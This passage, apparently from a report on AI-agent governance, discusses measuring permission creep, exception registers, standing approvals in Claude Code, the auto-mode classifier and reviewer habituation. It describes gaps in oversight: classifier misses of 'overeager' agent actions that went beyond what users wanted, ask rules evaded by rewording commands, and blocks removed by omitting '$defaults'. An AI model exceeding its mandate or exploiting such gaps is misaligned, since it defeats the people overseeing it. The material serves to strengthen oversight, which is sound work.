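The hardest part of all these measures is determining P(t), the set of permissions that the agent's work needs. Yu and colleagues could specify it because they had invented the work, but an owner has to estimate it, and each of the usual methods produces different errors.

The simplest method is to treat a permission as needed if the agent has used it recently. Amazon's IAM Access Analyzer shows when an account last used each policy and can draft a tighter policy from recent activity. *Secure IAM on AWS with Multi-Account Strategy* (2025) recommends running the tool periodically but warns that the drafts may be too strict.

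Measures based on recent use are too strict mainly because they miss rare but legitimate work, such as the annual accounts. If an agent opens last year's ledger on one day each January and the owner counts a permission as unused after 90 days, the permission to open the ledger will look unused for about 275 days of the year. Recovery is a worse case, because an agent may go for years without restoring a file from backup, and the company would discover only on the day it lost its data that it had removed the permission.

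A longer period solves the first problem. The owner can report how many permissions have gone unused for 90 days and how many for 13 months, and look for seasonal jobs among the permissions that appear only in the first count. No period is long enough to cover permissions needed for recovery, so the owner should list those by name and have the agent use them in a yearly drill, which also shows whether they still work. For occasional work, Microsoft advises keeping the agent's standing role minimal and activating extra rights only for the duration of a job. A mistaken removal then causes only a short delay, as long as someone can still activate the rights during an outage.

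Relying on the date of last use can also make an unneeded permission look necessary. Kern and co-authors note that access logs cannot reveal an excessive permission if its holder uses it. This matters more for agents than for most employees, because an agent may search every folder it can open before answering a simple question. The log will then show recent use of the personnel drive, although the work never required it. The owner can find such cases only by comparing the log with the agent's written purpose.

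**Code analysis.** Yeboah-Duako and Datta worked out which permissions were needed by analyzing the program's code instead of logs. This method finds the annual job because its code is there all year, but it misses calls that the program makes indirectly, such as through another company's library. To check for such errors, they ran five of the applications with the reduced permissions in a local imitation of Amazon's cloud, and 29 of 31 functions behaved as before. They attribute only one failure to the removed permissions, in which outside software made a call that their tool did not detect.

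If a function already used a service, the tool could let it keep other permissions the developers had granted for that service, in case the analysis had missed a call. Some unneeded permissions therefore count as needed, and the true excess may be larger than reported.

The method has a more basic limit with agents, because an agent's model chooses its tools as it runs, whereas a serverless function follows its code. Code analysis can establish which permissions a tool needs, but not whether the agent's job requires that tool.

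Comparing agents that do similar work can reveal permissions that one of them does not need. If nine of ten invoice agents work without access to the personnel drive, the tenth probably does not need it either. This method requires no activity log, but it assumes that the majority's permissions are correct. If an administrator gave all ten agents the same overly broad role, the comparison would not reveal the excess. This is likely when administrators grant permissions to groups. *Using Constraint Programming and Graph Representation Learning for Generating Interpretable Cloud Security* (2022) describes how a policy for a group gives every member access that only some members use. The method can also make the permissions of an agent with an unusual job look excessive, only because no other agent does the same work.

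Kern and co-authors suggest that new employees are a better comparison, because they have had no time to accumulate access and the permissions they receive on arrival are closer to what the job requires. The permissions that people gain or lose when they change jobs are also informative. The researchers tested this on the change logs of a pharmaceutical technology company with 35,559 digital identities. They derived rules about which roles go with which jobs, and found 1,157 role assignments that contradicted the 20 rules they selected. The company's experts confirmed that these included likely cases of excess access, but checking them all would have taken too much effort, so the rate of false alarms is unknown.

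The first day may be a less reliable guide for agents, because a pilot that began with an administrator role had the most excess permissions at the start.

An owner can avoid some of the guesswork about whether an agent still needs a permission by tying the permission to a task when granting it. *Lingering Authority* (2026) illustrates this with a coding agent that has to pass a new timeout setting from one file to another. The agent starts with access to the first file and its test. When it needs to edit the second file, it requests access, and a control system called PORTICO checks the request against an existing rule. The agent cannot write new rules. Once the edit is complete, PORTICO withdraws the access and refuses any further attempt to use it.

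This requires a task with a recognizable end. The wholesaler's reorganization had one, so the finance manager could have tied the right to delete files to that project in May and removed it when the project closed. Answering suppliers' mail has no end date, so the owner still has to rely on estimates for permissions like that.

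## Counting exceptions and loosened settings

Counts of excess permissions don't include changes like the wholesaler's in April and June, so the owner has to count exceptions separately. The owner can calculate six simple measures from the change record alone.

| Measure | Calculation | What a high value suggests |
|---|---|---|
| New exceptions | Exceptions granted this month per 1,000 agent actions | The rules often get in the way of the work |
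| Median age | Middle value of the ages of all exceptions in force | Temporary exceptions are lasting |
| Share past expiry | Exceptions in force after their expiry date, as a share of all in force | Nobody closes them |
| Renewals per exception | Renewals so far of the exceptions in force, divided by their number | People extend exceptions as a matter of routine |
| Self-approval | Share of new exceptions that the requester also approved | No second person considers the request |
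| Repeats | Exceptions in the past year to the same rule for the same reason | The rule itself has changed in practice |

The first measure, new exceptions per 1,000 actions, can mislead because it adjusts for growth. Suppose a company's agents carry out 40,000 actions in January and 120,000 in June, and managers grant 8 new exceptions in January and 18 in June. The rate falls from 0.20 to 0.15, but if nobody closes the old exceptions, the agents work under more of them every month. The owner should therefore also report the number of exceptions in force. Counting only the actions that a rule covers helps too. Otherwise, if the invoice agent starts reading ten times as many files, the rate for the payment rule drops even though the rule applies as often as before.

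The median age can also fall because new exceptions are granted, even if no old ones are closed. If five exceptions are 10, 20, 30, 200 and 300 days old, the median is 30 days. Granting six more today lowers it to zero, though the two oldest are still in force. A count of exceptions older than 90 days would stay at two.

A manager can keep the share of exceptions past expiry at zero by renewing them all on time. If the April exception had been set to expire on 15 May and the finance manager had renewed it each month, by the end of July it would show three renewals and no lapse. The actual exception had no expiry date, so it would never count as expired. Owners should treat an exception without a date as past expiry from the first day.

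Counting repeats only reveals exceptions that end and are granted again. If an exception never ends, the owner can count how many cases it covers. For example, if the wholesaler exempts payments under €500 from approval and 70 of its 100 monthly payments are below that amount, most payments now go through without approval.

### Exceptions that became routine in hospitals

Hospitals have long had this problem. Electronic record systems limit who can open a patient's record, but most let staff authorize themselves because a doctor may need a record at once in an emergency. This is called "breaking the glass". The review *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a Norwegian study in which 12,298 staff, about 45% of users, opened about half of 100,000 patient records this way.

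Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, analyzed the access logs of a hospital system that relied heavily on such exceptions and found them "too frequent and widespread to be considered exceptions". Self-authorization is easier to defend if someone can check the log afterwards, but this log was too large to check, and staff had often given preset or uninformative reasons. They may have had good grounds for nearly all of the exceptions, but nobody could have confirmed that from the log.

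An exception register for agents will have the same weakness if approvers pick "business need" from a menu. The owner can check for this by reading twenty entries a month and counting how many give a reason a colleague could verify. "The clerk is two weeks behind" counts, because a colleague can look at her queue.

Process plants keep a similar register for safety interlocks, the devices that shut equipment down when, for example, a tank is about to overflow. Technicians have to bypass an interlock to test or repair it, and the international standard IEC 61511 requires plants to authorize and log each bypass. A supervisor can then compare the log with the equipment's actual state, just as an agent's owner can compare the register with a fresh snapshot.

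### Erosion, better reporting or a bad rule

Recorded exceptions can also increase because people have started to record them, or because a rule never suited the work. Control charts can help an owner judge whether an increase is due to more than chance, but they do not show its cause.

The snapshot can show whether exceptions have increased or people are just recording more of them. Suppose the March snapshot shows 30 departures from the frozen baseline, 10 of which are in the register, and by June the register has 24. If the June snapshot again shows 30 departures, people are recording more of what was already there. If it shows 72, they are still recording only a third, and the real number has more than doubled. Late entries can also create a false rise, so each entry needs both the date someone granted the exception and the date someone recorded it.

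A badly drawn rule tends to produce clusters of exceptions, in which many people working with different agents ask for relief from the same rule and name the same ordinary job. Rostad and Edsberg saw some entries like this in their logs, and found that the informative reasons were a starting point for working out how staff could get the same access without an exception. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), a doctoral thesis, similarly concludes that clinicians must be able to bypass controls because care is unpredictable, but that the rules should fit the way care proceeds so that fewer bypasses are necessary.

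At the wholesaler, most requests for exceptions might be for monthly bills from the same few utilities. The company could then exempt recurring bills for the usual amount if the supplier's bank account has not changed. Requests should then nearly stop. If people soon want exceptions to the new rule too, the wording of the old one was probably not the main problem, and deadlines or tedium are more likely causes.

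Rewriting a rule, though, brings the number of exceptions down whether or not the new rule protects anything. The June change removed a check entirely, so nobody needed an exception to it any more. Because the company can improve its exception figures this way, the owner should record each rewritten rule as a change from the frozen baseline and note which other check, if any, makes up for the lost protection.

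### How one click creates a standing rule

Most exceptions granted to coding agents are never entered in a register. In manual mode, Claude Code asks before it runs a shell command, and the user can allow the command once or choose "Yes, and don't ask again". According to Anthropic, the second choice saves a rule in the project's local settings file when the request is for a shell command or a web domain, and the rule applies to all future sessions anywhere in that repository. For file edits, the approval ends with the session. An older version of Anthropic's documentation, *Configure permissions*, describes the same difference and calls the saved approval permanent.

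The saved rule is often broader than the command on the screen. When the agent wants to run `npm test`, which starts a project's tests, the prompt includes an option to allow `npm test *` without asking again, where the asterisk stands for any text that follows. If the user approves several commands joined in one line, a single click can save up to five rules. Claude Code offers the option only when the prompt can show everything the rule would allow, which helps users who read the prompt.

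These are poor exceptions by the measures above. The person who wants the job finished also approves the exception, and the saved rule has no expiry date or stated reason. Users can attach a comment to most one-time answers, but Anthropic does not offer the comment field on the options that save a rule. The standard prompt also lets people save a yes but not a no. Anyone who wants a permanent prohibition has to add it to the settings, so over time the settings file fills up with permissions.

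An administrator can limit the effect of saved approvals with an "ask" rule in the organization's settings. If the rule covers file deletion, Claude Code keeps asking before it deletes files, even if a user has saved a more specific approval. But the rule only matches the usual wording of a command, so the agent can run the same program in another form without triggering it.

A company can count new standing approvals without opening every settings file. The activity events that Anthropic customers can export include the source of each decision, and one of the source labels is "user_permanent". If a month's events contain 60 decisions with that label among 40,000 actions, the rate is 1.5 per 1,000 actions. Before relying on this rate, the company can save one rule, run the same command again and check which label the second run gets. If the second run is also labeled "user_permanent", the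 count mixes new rules with uses of old ones.

Niemi, writing for the software company Elastic, also points out that customers have to switch on the export for Claude Code, and that by default it hides the details of each action. With those details hidden, the owner can see that someone saved a rule, but not whether it allows running tests or deleting files. Rules that users type into a settings file by hand may not appear among these decisions, so the monthly snapshot should also include the number of rules in each file, with wildcards again counted separately.

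### What the settings files contain

The security vendor UpGuard (2026) counted the rules in 18,470 local Claude Code settings files from public GitHub projects. In 22.2% of the files, a rule let the agent delete files without asking. In 19.7%, a rule let it send code changes to a shared repository, and in 14.5%, a rule let it run any Python program. Some files had more than one of these rules. Only 1.1% had any deny rule.

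These figures come from an unusual sample because, as UpGuard acknowledges, developers normally keep local settings files out of their repositories. Those who published them may be less careful than others, or may have been working on hobby projects. UpGuard also counts each file as one user, although a developer can have a file for every project. The share of deny rules is low partly because the software's prompts add only permissions to this file, and any prohibitions may be in another one. The study looked at the files at one point in time, so it cannot show whether they were growing.

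A rule's effect can also change while the file stays the same. The second most common permission in the sample, in 29.0% of the files, was for `find`, a search command that UpGuard counts as a serious risk because it can also delete files or run other programs. In the current version of Claude Code, however, a general rule for `find` does not cover those uses, and in manual mode the agent has to ask first. Anyone comparing settings over time therefore needs to record the software version with each count.

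Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created a rule allowing some shell commands, and that this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. About 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules that were nearly as broad, such as permission to run any Python program. If these are shares of all active users, as the wording suggests, almost everyone who had created a rule had created a very broad one. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, which has no permission prompts.

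This is the clearest published sign that settings in a widely used agent loosen over time. However, a saved rule stays until someone deletes it, so the share of users who have one will tend to rise even if people save new rules at a constant or falling rate. The number of new rules per 1,000 actions would be a better measure of whether the habit itself is spreading. The accumulated rules matter more for the safety margin, since the agent can use all of them. Anthropic published the numbers to argue for replacing manual approval and did not say how many of the users worked in isolated environments, where broad rules do little harm.

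### Auto mode as a replacement guardrail

Anthropic introduced auto mode to address approval prompts that users nearly always accept. In this mode, a language model serves as a classifier, judging each action in place of the person who would have approved it. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on three of Anthropic's subscription plans have started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had set another default. Whether this change shrinks the safety margin depends on which actions the classifier stops compared with those people used to stop.

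Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a launch design in which the classifier does not check file reads, text searches, file edits inside the project, or anything that a user's narrow permission rules allow. It checks all other actions, including most shell commands, web requests, uses of outside tools and file changes beyond the project. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action.

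Broad permission rules would defeat the purpose of auto mode, so when a session enters it, Claude Code suspends rules that allow any shell command, any program in a language such as Python, or any script run through a package manager. The rules stay in the settings file and apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. A developer could collect broad rules for a year without any effect, then reactivate them all with one keystroke. Owners should keep counting these rules and delete them while nobody depends on them.

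At launch, Anthropic found that the system wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. It also missed 17% of 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With only 52 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate is wide, at about 9% to 30%.

These rates reflect Anthropic's choice, made for every customer, to accept more misses in exchange for fewer wrongful blocks. The classifier runs a quick filter, then a slower review of whatever the filter flags. On its own, the filter missed only 6.6% of the overeager actions but blocked 8.5% of the ordinary ones. If an agent takes 1,000 ordinary actions a day, the filter alone would wrongly block 85 of them, and the two stages together would block 4.

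In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For example, the user had approved something similar earlier in the same session, or had asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, which the classifier treated as permission for the much larger action of overwriting the shared history.

Later tests used other material, and the system changed between them.

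| Test | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| 52 real overeager actions, at launch | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside, at launch | 5.7% |
| 1,053 dangerous commands, also shown to human testers, 2026 | 11% |
| Artificial attacks by the safety company Apollo Research, 2026 | 12%, then 7% after improvements |

Nobody has published a repeat of the test on real overeager actions, so the lower numbers do not show that the 17% has fallen. Apollo's result is still encouraging. Part of its second test used attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. Of those attacks, the improved classifier caught about half of the ones the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of the ones the earlier version had caught.

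Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% in auto mode. The difference supports the new check, but users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. A model graded the harm, and the sample contained only flagged sessions from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data.

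At launch, Anthropic described auto mode as a substantial improvement for people who had been skipping all prompts, but arguably a step backward for those who had carefully reviewed every action. In the test with 1,053 people, participants caught far fewer of the dangerous commands than the classifier did, so careful reviewers may be rare. A company that switches should still record which mode each team used before, because the switch can reduce the safety margin for some teams even if it increases it for others.

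### What to monitor in auto mode

Customers can adjust the new guardrail, so it can erode too. At launch they could edit three parts of the classifier's instructions: the trusted environment, the block rules and the exceptions. Anthropic has since split the block rules into two lists.

| List | What it contains | What loosens it |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Repositories, web domains and storage that count as the company's own | A new or broader entry |
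| Allow | Exceptions to the ordinary blocks | A new exception |
| Soft deny | Blocks that an exception or a specific request from the user can override | Removing or narrowing a block |
| Hard deny | Blocks that neither exceptions nor requests can override | Removing or narrowing a block |

The number of entries is a weak measure here because people write entries as ordinary sentences. One entry might name a single storage folder, while another might mark the whole internal network as trusted. Someone has to read each new entry and record what it adds.

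Leaving the entry `$defaults` out of a customer's list can remove many blocks at once, because the customer's own lines then replace Anthropic's built-in rules. In the soft-deny list, this would remove the blocks on overwriting shared history and on releasing software to live systems. In the hard-deny list, it would remove the block on sending data outside. An alert for any list without `$defaults` is easy to set up and should take priority over any count. The omission is legitimate in one case, when Claude Code's setup command writes the environment list without `$defaults` and copies the built-in entries into it. That list no longer picks up Anthropic's updates, so the owner should check it after each release.

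Administrators should also watch the exceptions that individual developers add. All the lists combine, and a developer's exception can override one of the organization's soft blocks. If an action must never happen, the organization has to prohibit it in its central permission settings, which apply before the classifier runs.

Blocked work creates pressure to loosen these lists, as it did with the prompts. If the user has not described any trusted environment, Claude Code offers to draft the entries after several blocks. This is often sensible, because a classifier without information about the company's own repositories will block routine work. But the user has to accept or reject the draft as a whole, and so can accept a broad entry along with the useful ones.

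The number of blocked actions per 1,000 is worth tracking alongside these edits. Cowork's exported events include the permission mode and the classifier's verdict, and Claude Code can run a customer's script whenever the classifier denies an action. If blocks become rarer just after someone widens the environment list, the edit is probably the reason, and the agent's behavior may not have changed.

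The built-in rules can change too. At launch, they blocked the agent from sending code straight to a project's main branch, which could bypass review. Anthropic now allows this by default for the repository the agent is working in, but still blocks overwriting the branch's history. A company that had relied on the original block would have lost it without changing any settings. It can restore a human check by adding an ask rule, though the same limits on wording apply as before.

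To see who made a change, the owner can save the output of two commands on each machine every month. `claude auto-mode defaults` prints Anthropic's built-in lists, and `claude auto-mode config` prints the lists in force on that machine. If the first output differs from last month's, Anthropic made the change. If only the second output has changed, someone at the company edited the settings, and the change record should show who approved it.

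## Checking whether human approval still stops anything

Many companies still want a person to approve an agent's riskier actions, and some want approval for every action. The settings show that an approval step exists, but not whether the reviewer would stop a bad request.

When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August 2026, it put the figure at 97%. Anthropic did not explain how it calculated either figure, so the difference may not reflect a real increase. Rates this high suggest that people approve requests without reading them, but could also occur if nearly all the requests were fine.

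An approval rate combines two unknowns. Let b be the share of requests that are bad and c the share of bad requests that the reviewer catches. If the reviewer never rejects a good request, then

approval rate = 1 − b × c

With an approval rate of 93%, the share of requests that are bad (b) times the share of those the reviewer catches (c) is 7%. The agent may make 7 bad requests in every 100 and have them all caught, or make 35 and have one in five caught.

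A rising approval rate is just as ambiguous. Suppose a reviewer handles 1,000 requests a quarter:

| | First quarter | A year later, if the agent has improved | A year later, if the reviewer reads less closely | A year later, if both have happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad requests | 50 | 10 | 50 | 10 |
| Caught | 40 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Let through | 10 | 2 | 42 | 10 |
| Approval rate | 96% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 100% |

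A better agent and a less attentive reviewer produce the same approval rate, but 2 bad requests get through in the first case and 42 in the second. If both happen, 10 get through, the same number as in the first quarter, so nobody notices that the review no longer stops anything. If a new model or a new kind of work then brings the number of bad requests back to 50, all 50 will get through.

Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents to them but 3% of permission prompts, so they evidently do object to some things. The gap is weak evidence that they approve prompts without paying attention, because a plan gives people more to disagree with than a request to run the tests.

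Measuring c requires knowing which requests are bad. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers, a research vendor replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Willison, who wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection, accepts that this kind of approval fatigue is real.

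The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most users. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start.

How much people catch also depends on the kind of request. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of those 7. Of these participants, 79% refused to let the agent announce their trip publicly, but only 12% stopped it from phoning the airport to confirm a flight. Many people would welcome that call, so part of the variation reflects disagreement about what counts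 as overreach.

Asking reviewers whether they feel in control can't replace measuring what they catch. Yan's participants reported high control under all three permission designs tested, including one in which they blocked only about 40% of out-of-scope actions.

### What happened to 400 code reviewers

The experiments lasted minutes or hours, too short to show erosion that takes months. The best long-term evidence comes from *pull requests*, proposed code changes that someone can review before they are added to a program. GitHub, where many projects keep their code, records who reviewed each pull request and when.

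In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) used a public collection of pull requests that coding agents had submitted to GitHub projects over about seven months. They selected the 400 people who had reviewed at least ten of these, which gave them 11,429 reviews. They then divided the reviews into ten equal groups, or deciles, by how much experience the reviewer had with agents' code at the time. A reviewer on GitHub can approve a pull request, ask for changes or only comment.

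| Measure | First decile (least experience) | Tenth decile (most experience) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Reviews that only commented | 60.9% | 52.0% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points between the two extremes, and comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Comparing the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews is a better guide to the typical change, and by that measure the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less so, and the rest did not change. Reviews also came later, at a median of 13.5 hours after the pull request was opened, up from 3.9 hours.

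The approval rate for agents' code rose from 30.7% in January 2025 to 41.7% in July, while the rate for human-written code in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers did not become more lenient in general. The agents' pull requests did not get smaller over the period, so reviewers were not simply approving easier work. Although 728 people reviewed both kinds of code, the comparison uses monthly averages and does not follow individual reviewers. Agents may also have taken over the simpler changes, leaving people to write the harder ones.

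Yu and colleagues consider three explanations for the rise in approval rates. Reviewers may have learned from experience that the agents' code was good. Their backlogs may have grown, so that pull requests waited longer and were then approved. Or they may have become habituated, approving by reflex after many good experiences. The researchers favor habituation combined with a growing workload, because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most (a correlation of −0.56). They argue that reviewers who had only gained justified trust would have approved more but inspected the code as closely as before.

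This argument is weaker than it looks because the study measured comments, not inspection, and even a careful reviewer comments less on better code. The correlation is also partly built in, because comment-only reviews became rarer and they naturally contain more comments than approvals do. Waiting time does not measure inspection either, since it includes the hours before anyone looked at the pull request.

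The biggest gap, which the researchers acknowledge, is that they had no direct measure of the quality of the agents' code over time. If the code improved, approving more of it was reasonable.

### What later defects add

*Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) partly fills this gap, using data from the same family. It followed pull requests for 30 days after projects had accepted them and looked for later ones that fixed an error the first had introduced. It found such a fix for 3.68% of the agents' pull requests and 2.34% of the human ones. Within the same projects, the odds of such a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

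By mid-2025, reviewers were approving agents' code more readily than human code, although the agents' code needed fixing more often. This is evidence, but not proof, that the reviewers' trust was unjustified. The study compares agents with people, not early months with late ones, so the agents' code may have been improving while still being worse than human code.

One company's records point more toward workload. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined 28 months of data from a software company that had told its engineers to double their output with AI. Pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%.

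The median reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month but gave twice as many approvals without a comment. Reviewers seem to have spread a fixed amount of attention over more work. An average per pull request would have made each reviewer seem less careful.

The share of changes that engineers later withdrew did not rise, and He and colleagues found no clear increase in follow-up fixes. Human review may already have been catching little, or the code may have improved. Automated reviewers may also have compensated, since their coverage rose from about 19% to 84% of pull requests. If so, the company replaced one check with another, and its safety margin may not have shrunk. The researchers caution that these measures miss defects nobody has noticed yet.

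Some studies show no loss of scrutiny. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the share of agents' pull requests that projects accepted without review fell steadily. Projects that skipped reviews did so much more often for agents' test changes (69%) than for agents' bug fixes (25%), which suggests they were prioritizing. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests received slightly more comments than human ones in every quarter. Both papers report averages over projects or quarters, so a steady supply of careful newcomers could hide a decline in each person's scrutiny.

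### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

A person can also supervise an agent by watching it work and stepping in. Anthropic uses this to explain why experienced Claude Code users both auto-approve and interrupt more often than new ones. In its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, the share of sessions with full auto-approve doubled to over 40% by a user's 750th session, while interruptions rose from about 5% to 9% of turns, where a turn is the agent's work from a user's message until it stops.

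One reason to read this as a change of style is that a user who must approve each action can refuse a bad one at the prompt and rarely needs to interrupt, while a user on auto-approve can object only by interrupting. If, per 1,000 actions, a user refuses 30 and interrupts 5 times in January, then refuses none and interrupts 35 times in June, the user is objecting just as often. If interruptions rise only to 10, the user is objecting much less, because either the agent has improved or the user has stopped watching. A company should therefore count refusals and interruptions together.

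Apart from harder tasks, Anthropic names the default settings as a possible cause, because they push new users toward approving each action individually. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been less cautious from the start.

Most interruptions have little to do with safety. In Anthropic's data, people most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by cases where the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 65% said they stepped in when the agent misunderstood the task, compared with 34% when it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Interruptions that stopped a risky action should therefore be counted separately.

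The survey gives mixed support to the idea that watching replaces approving. Fifty-seven percent of the developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. But those who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to approve actions without close review more often, and they did not use more safeguards. These are self-reports, and the survey did not measure how closely anyone watched.

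Watching agents also gets harder as they work longer on their own. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. Few people will follow every step for that long, and interrupting an agent does not reverse a payment it has already sent.

Anthropic's own employees provide the clearest case of supervision falling for a good reason. From August to December 2025, their average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. If trust is justified, intervention should fall as results improve, as it did here. However, Claude itself judged whether the tasks had succeeded, and an agent can complete a task while doing something it should not have done along the way.

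Later publications do not update the auto-approve and interruption rates. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026, reports that one prompt set off about 5 actions in a typical novice's session and 12 in an expert's, so experts have more to check for each instruction they give. In August, Anthropic added that 62% of users had at some point run Claude Code in bypass mode or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command. Auto mode became the default for many new sessions that month, so any later rise in sessions without manual approval may be due to the new default and not to greater trust among users. Companies that track these rates should record each change of default alongside them.

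### A simulation of reviewer fatigue

If reviewers tire, asking them about more actions can make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores this with a simple model of how reliable a reviewer is after a number of reviews:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of actions the reviewer has already checked, C is the reviewer's capacity, and r(ℓ) is the chance of catching a dangerous action. With a capacity of 25, that chance stays at 100% through the first 25 reviews, then falls by two percentage points with each further review, to 80% after 35 reviews and a minimum of 20% after 65.

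In the simulation, a guard program gives each of 125 actions a risk score, sends those above a threshold to the reviewer, and lets the others run. Dangerous actions can get through because the guard scored them too low or because a tired reviewer approved them. Lowering the threshold reduces the guard's misses but increases the reviewer's.

| Capacity | Best share of actions to send to the reviewer | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
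|---|---|---|---|
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |

When the reviewer sees all 125 actions, nearly half of them arrive after reliability has dropped to its floor.

The experiment supports the direction of the effect, but these percentages don't predict its size. Turan assumed the fatigue curve and did not measure it in people, and the simulated reviewer never takes a break. Turan labeled two-thirds of the actions as needing approval or a block, far more than in ordinary work. Fresh reviewers in the model also catch everything, whereas Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session.

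Showing people fewer prompts does not guarantee that they review them more carefully either. One group in Yan's experiment set standing rules in advance and then saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18. That group blocked only about 40% of the out-of-scope actions, and most of the rest went ahead because a participant approved them. The sessions were probably too short for fatigue to matter much. Still, a company that cuts prompts should check whether people review the remaining ones better. It can start by comparing each reviewer's first 20 decisions of the day with the later ones.

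### Signals to read together

The studies suggest six signals, each of which can mislead on its own.

| Signal | How to measure it | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | Approvals as a share of all decisions | It rises when the agent improves |
| Depth of comments | Share of reviews with a remark about something specific in the request | Good work leaves little to say |
| Active review time | Time from opening a request to deciding on it, without the wait beforehand | An open window does not prove that anyone is reading |
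| Runs of approvals | Longest series of decisions without a rejection | Long runs are normal when bad requests are rare |
| Objections | Refusals plus interruptions per 1,000 actions | Most concern the quality of the work, not its safety |
| Defects found later | Share of approved requests that someone has to correct within 30 days | Nobody can count a defect before noticing it |

Teams should measure each signal separately for low-risk and high-risk requests, because people may save their attention for the requests that matter. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about how they handle permission requests. Of these, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% approved by default. But 76.6% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully. If that is true, the average review time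 can fall without much loss of protection. The loss is more serious if review time also falls for deletions and payments.

Teams also need separate figures for reviews of an agent's finished work and approvals of its actions, because a team that reviews code carefully may still approve actions without checking them closely. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 67% among the other developers, a difference that could be due to chance.

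Active review time is most informative when it is short. Nobody can read a forty-line command in two seconds, so a rising share of two-second approvals for long commands is strong evidence of inattention. A long review time proves little, because the reviewer may have been on the phone. If a decision depends on a document, such as an invoice, the share of approvals given without opening it is a better measure than time.

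Long runs of approvals can happen by chance, so an alarm threshold has to be calculated. If a reviewer rejects 3% of requests, scattered at random, the longest run of approvals among 1,000 requests will typically be around 120. An alarm set at 50 approvals in a row would flag nearly every such reviewer. The wholesaler's clerk approved 900 changes to supplier records in a row. Even if she had earlier rejected only 1% of these changes, the chance of such a run would be 0.99⁹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 8,500. Something must have changed, but the run alone does not show what.

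Defects are the most useful signal and the hardest to collect. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that 22.9% of the agents' accepted pull requests were followed within 30 days by a fix touching the same files, but manual checking showed that only 4.5% were followed by a fix for an error they had introduced. An automatic count can therefore overstate defects about fivefold, so someone has to check at least a sample. Half the fixes came within the first week, which makes a 30-day window practical for code. A wrong bank account may go unnoticed for longer, perhaps until a supplier complains about an unpaid invoice. The people who look for defects should not be the ones who approved the requests.

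Certain combinations of these signals separate the explanations better than any single one.

| What the signals show | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Approvals rise; review time and comments fall even for high-risk requests; objections fall; defects rise or stay level | Habituation |
| Approvals rise; review time falls only for routine requests; objections fall; independent checks find fewer defects | Justified trust |
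| Refusals fall, but interruptions rise by about as much; defects stay level | A change in the style of supervision |
| Each reviewer writes as many comments as before, but handles more requests; queues grow | Too much work for the available reviewers |
| Approvals rise and comments fall; nobody checks for defects | Unknown |

Defects can stay level while reviewers become habituated to approving requests, because the agent can make fewer mistakes as reviewers miss a larger share of them, as in the example with 1,000 requests. When the signals don't show whether this is happening, planting a bad request can test whether reviewers still catch it.

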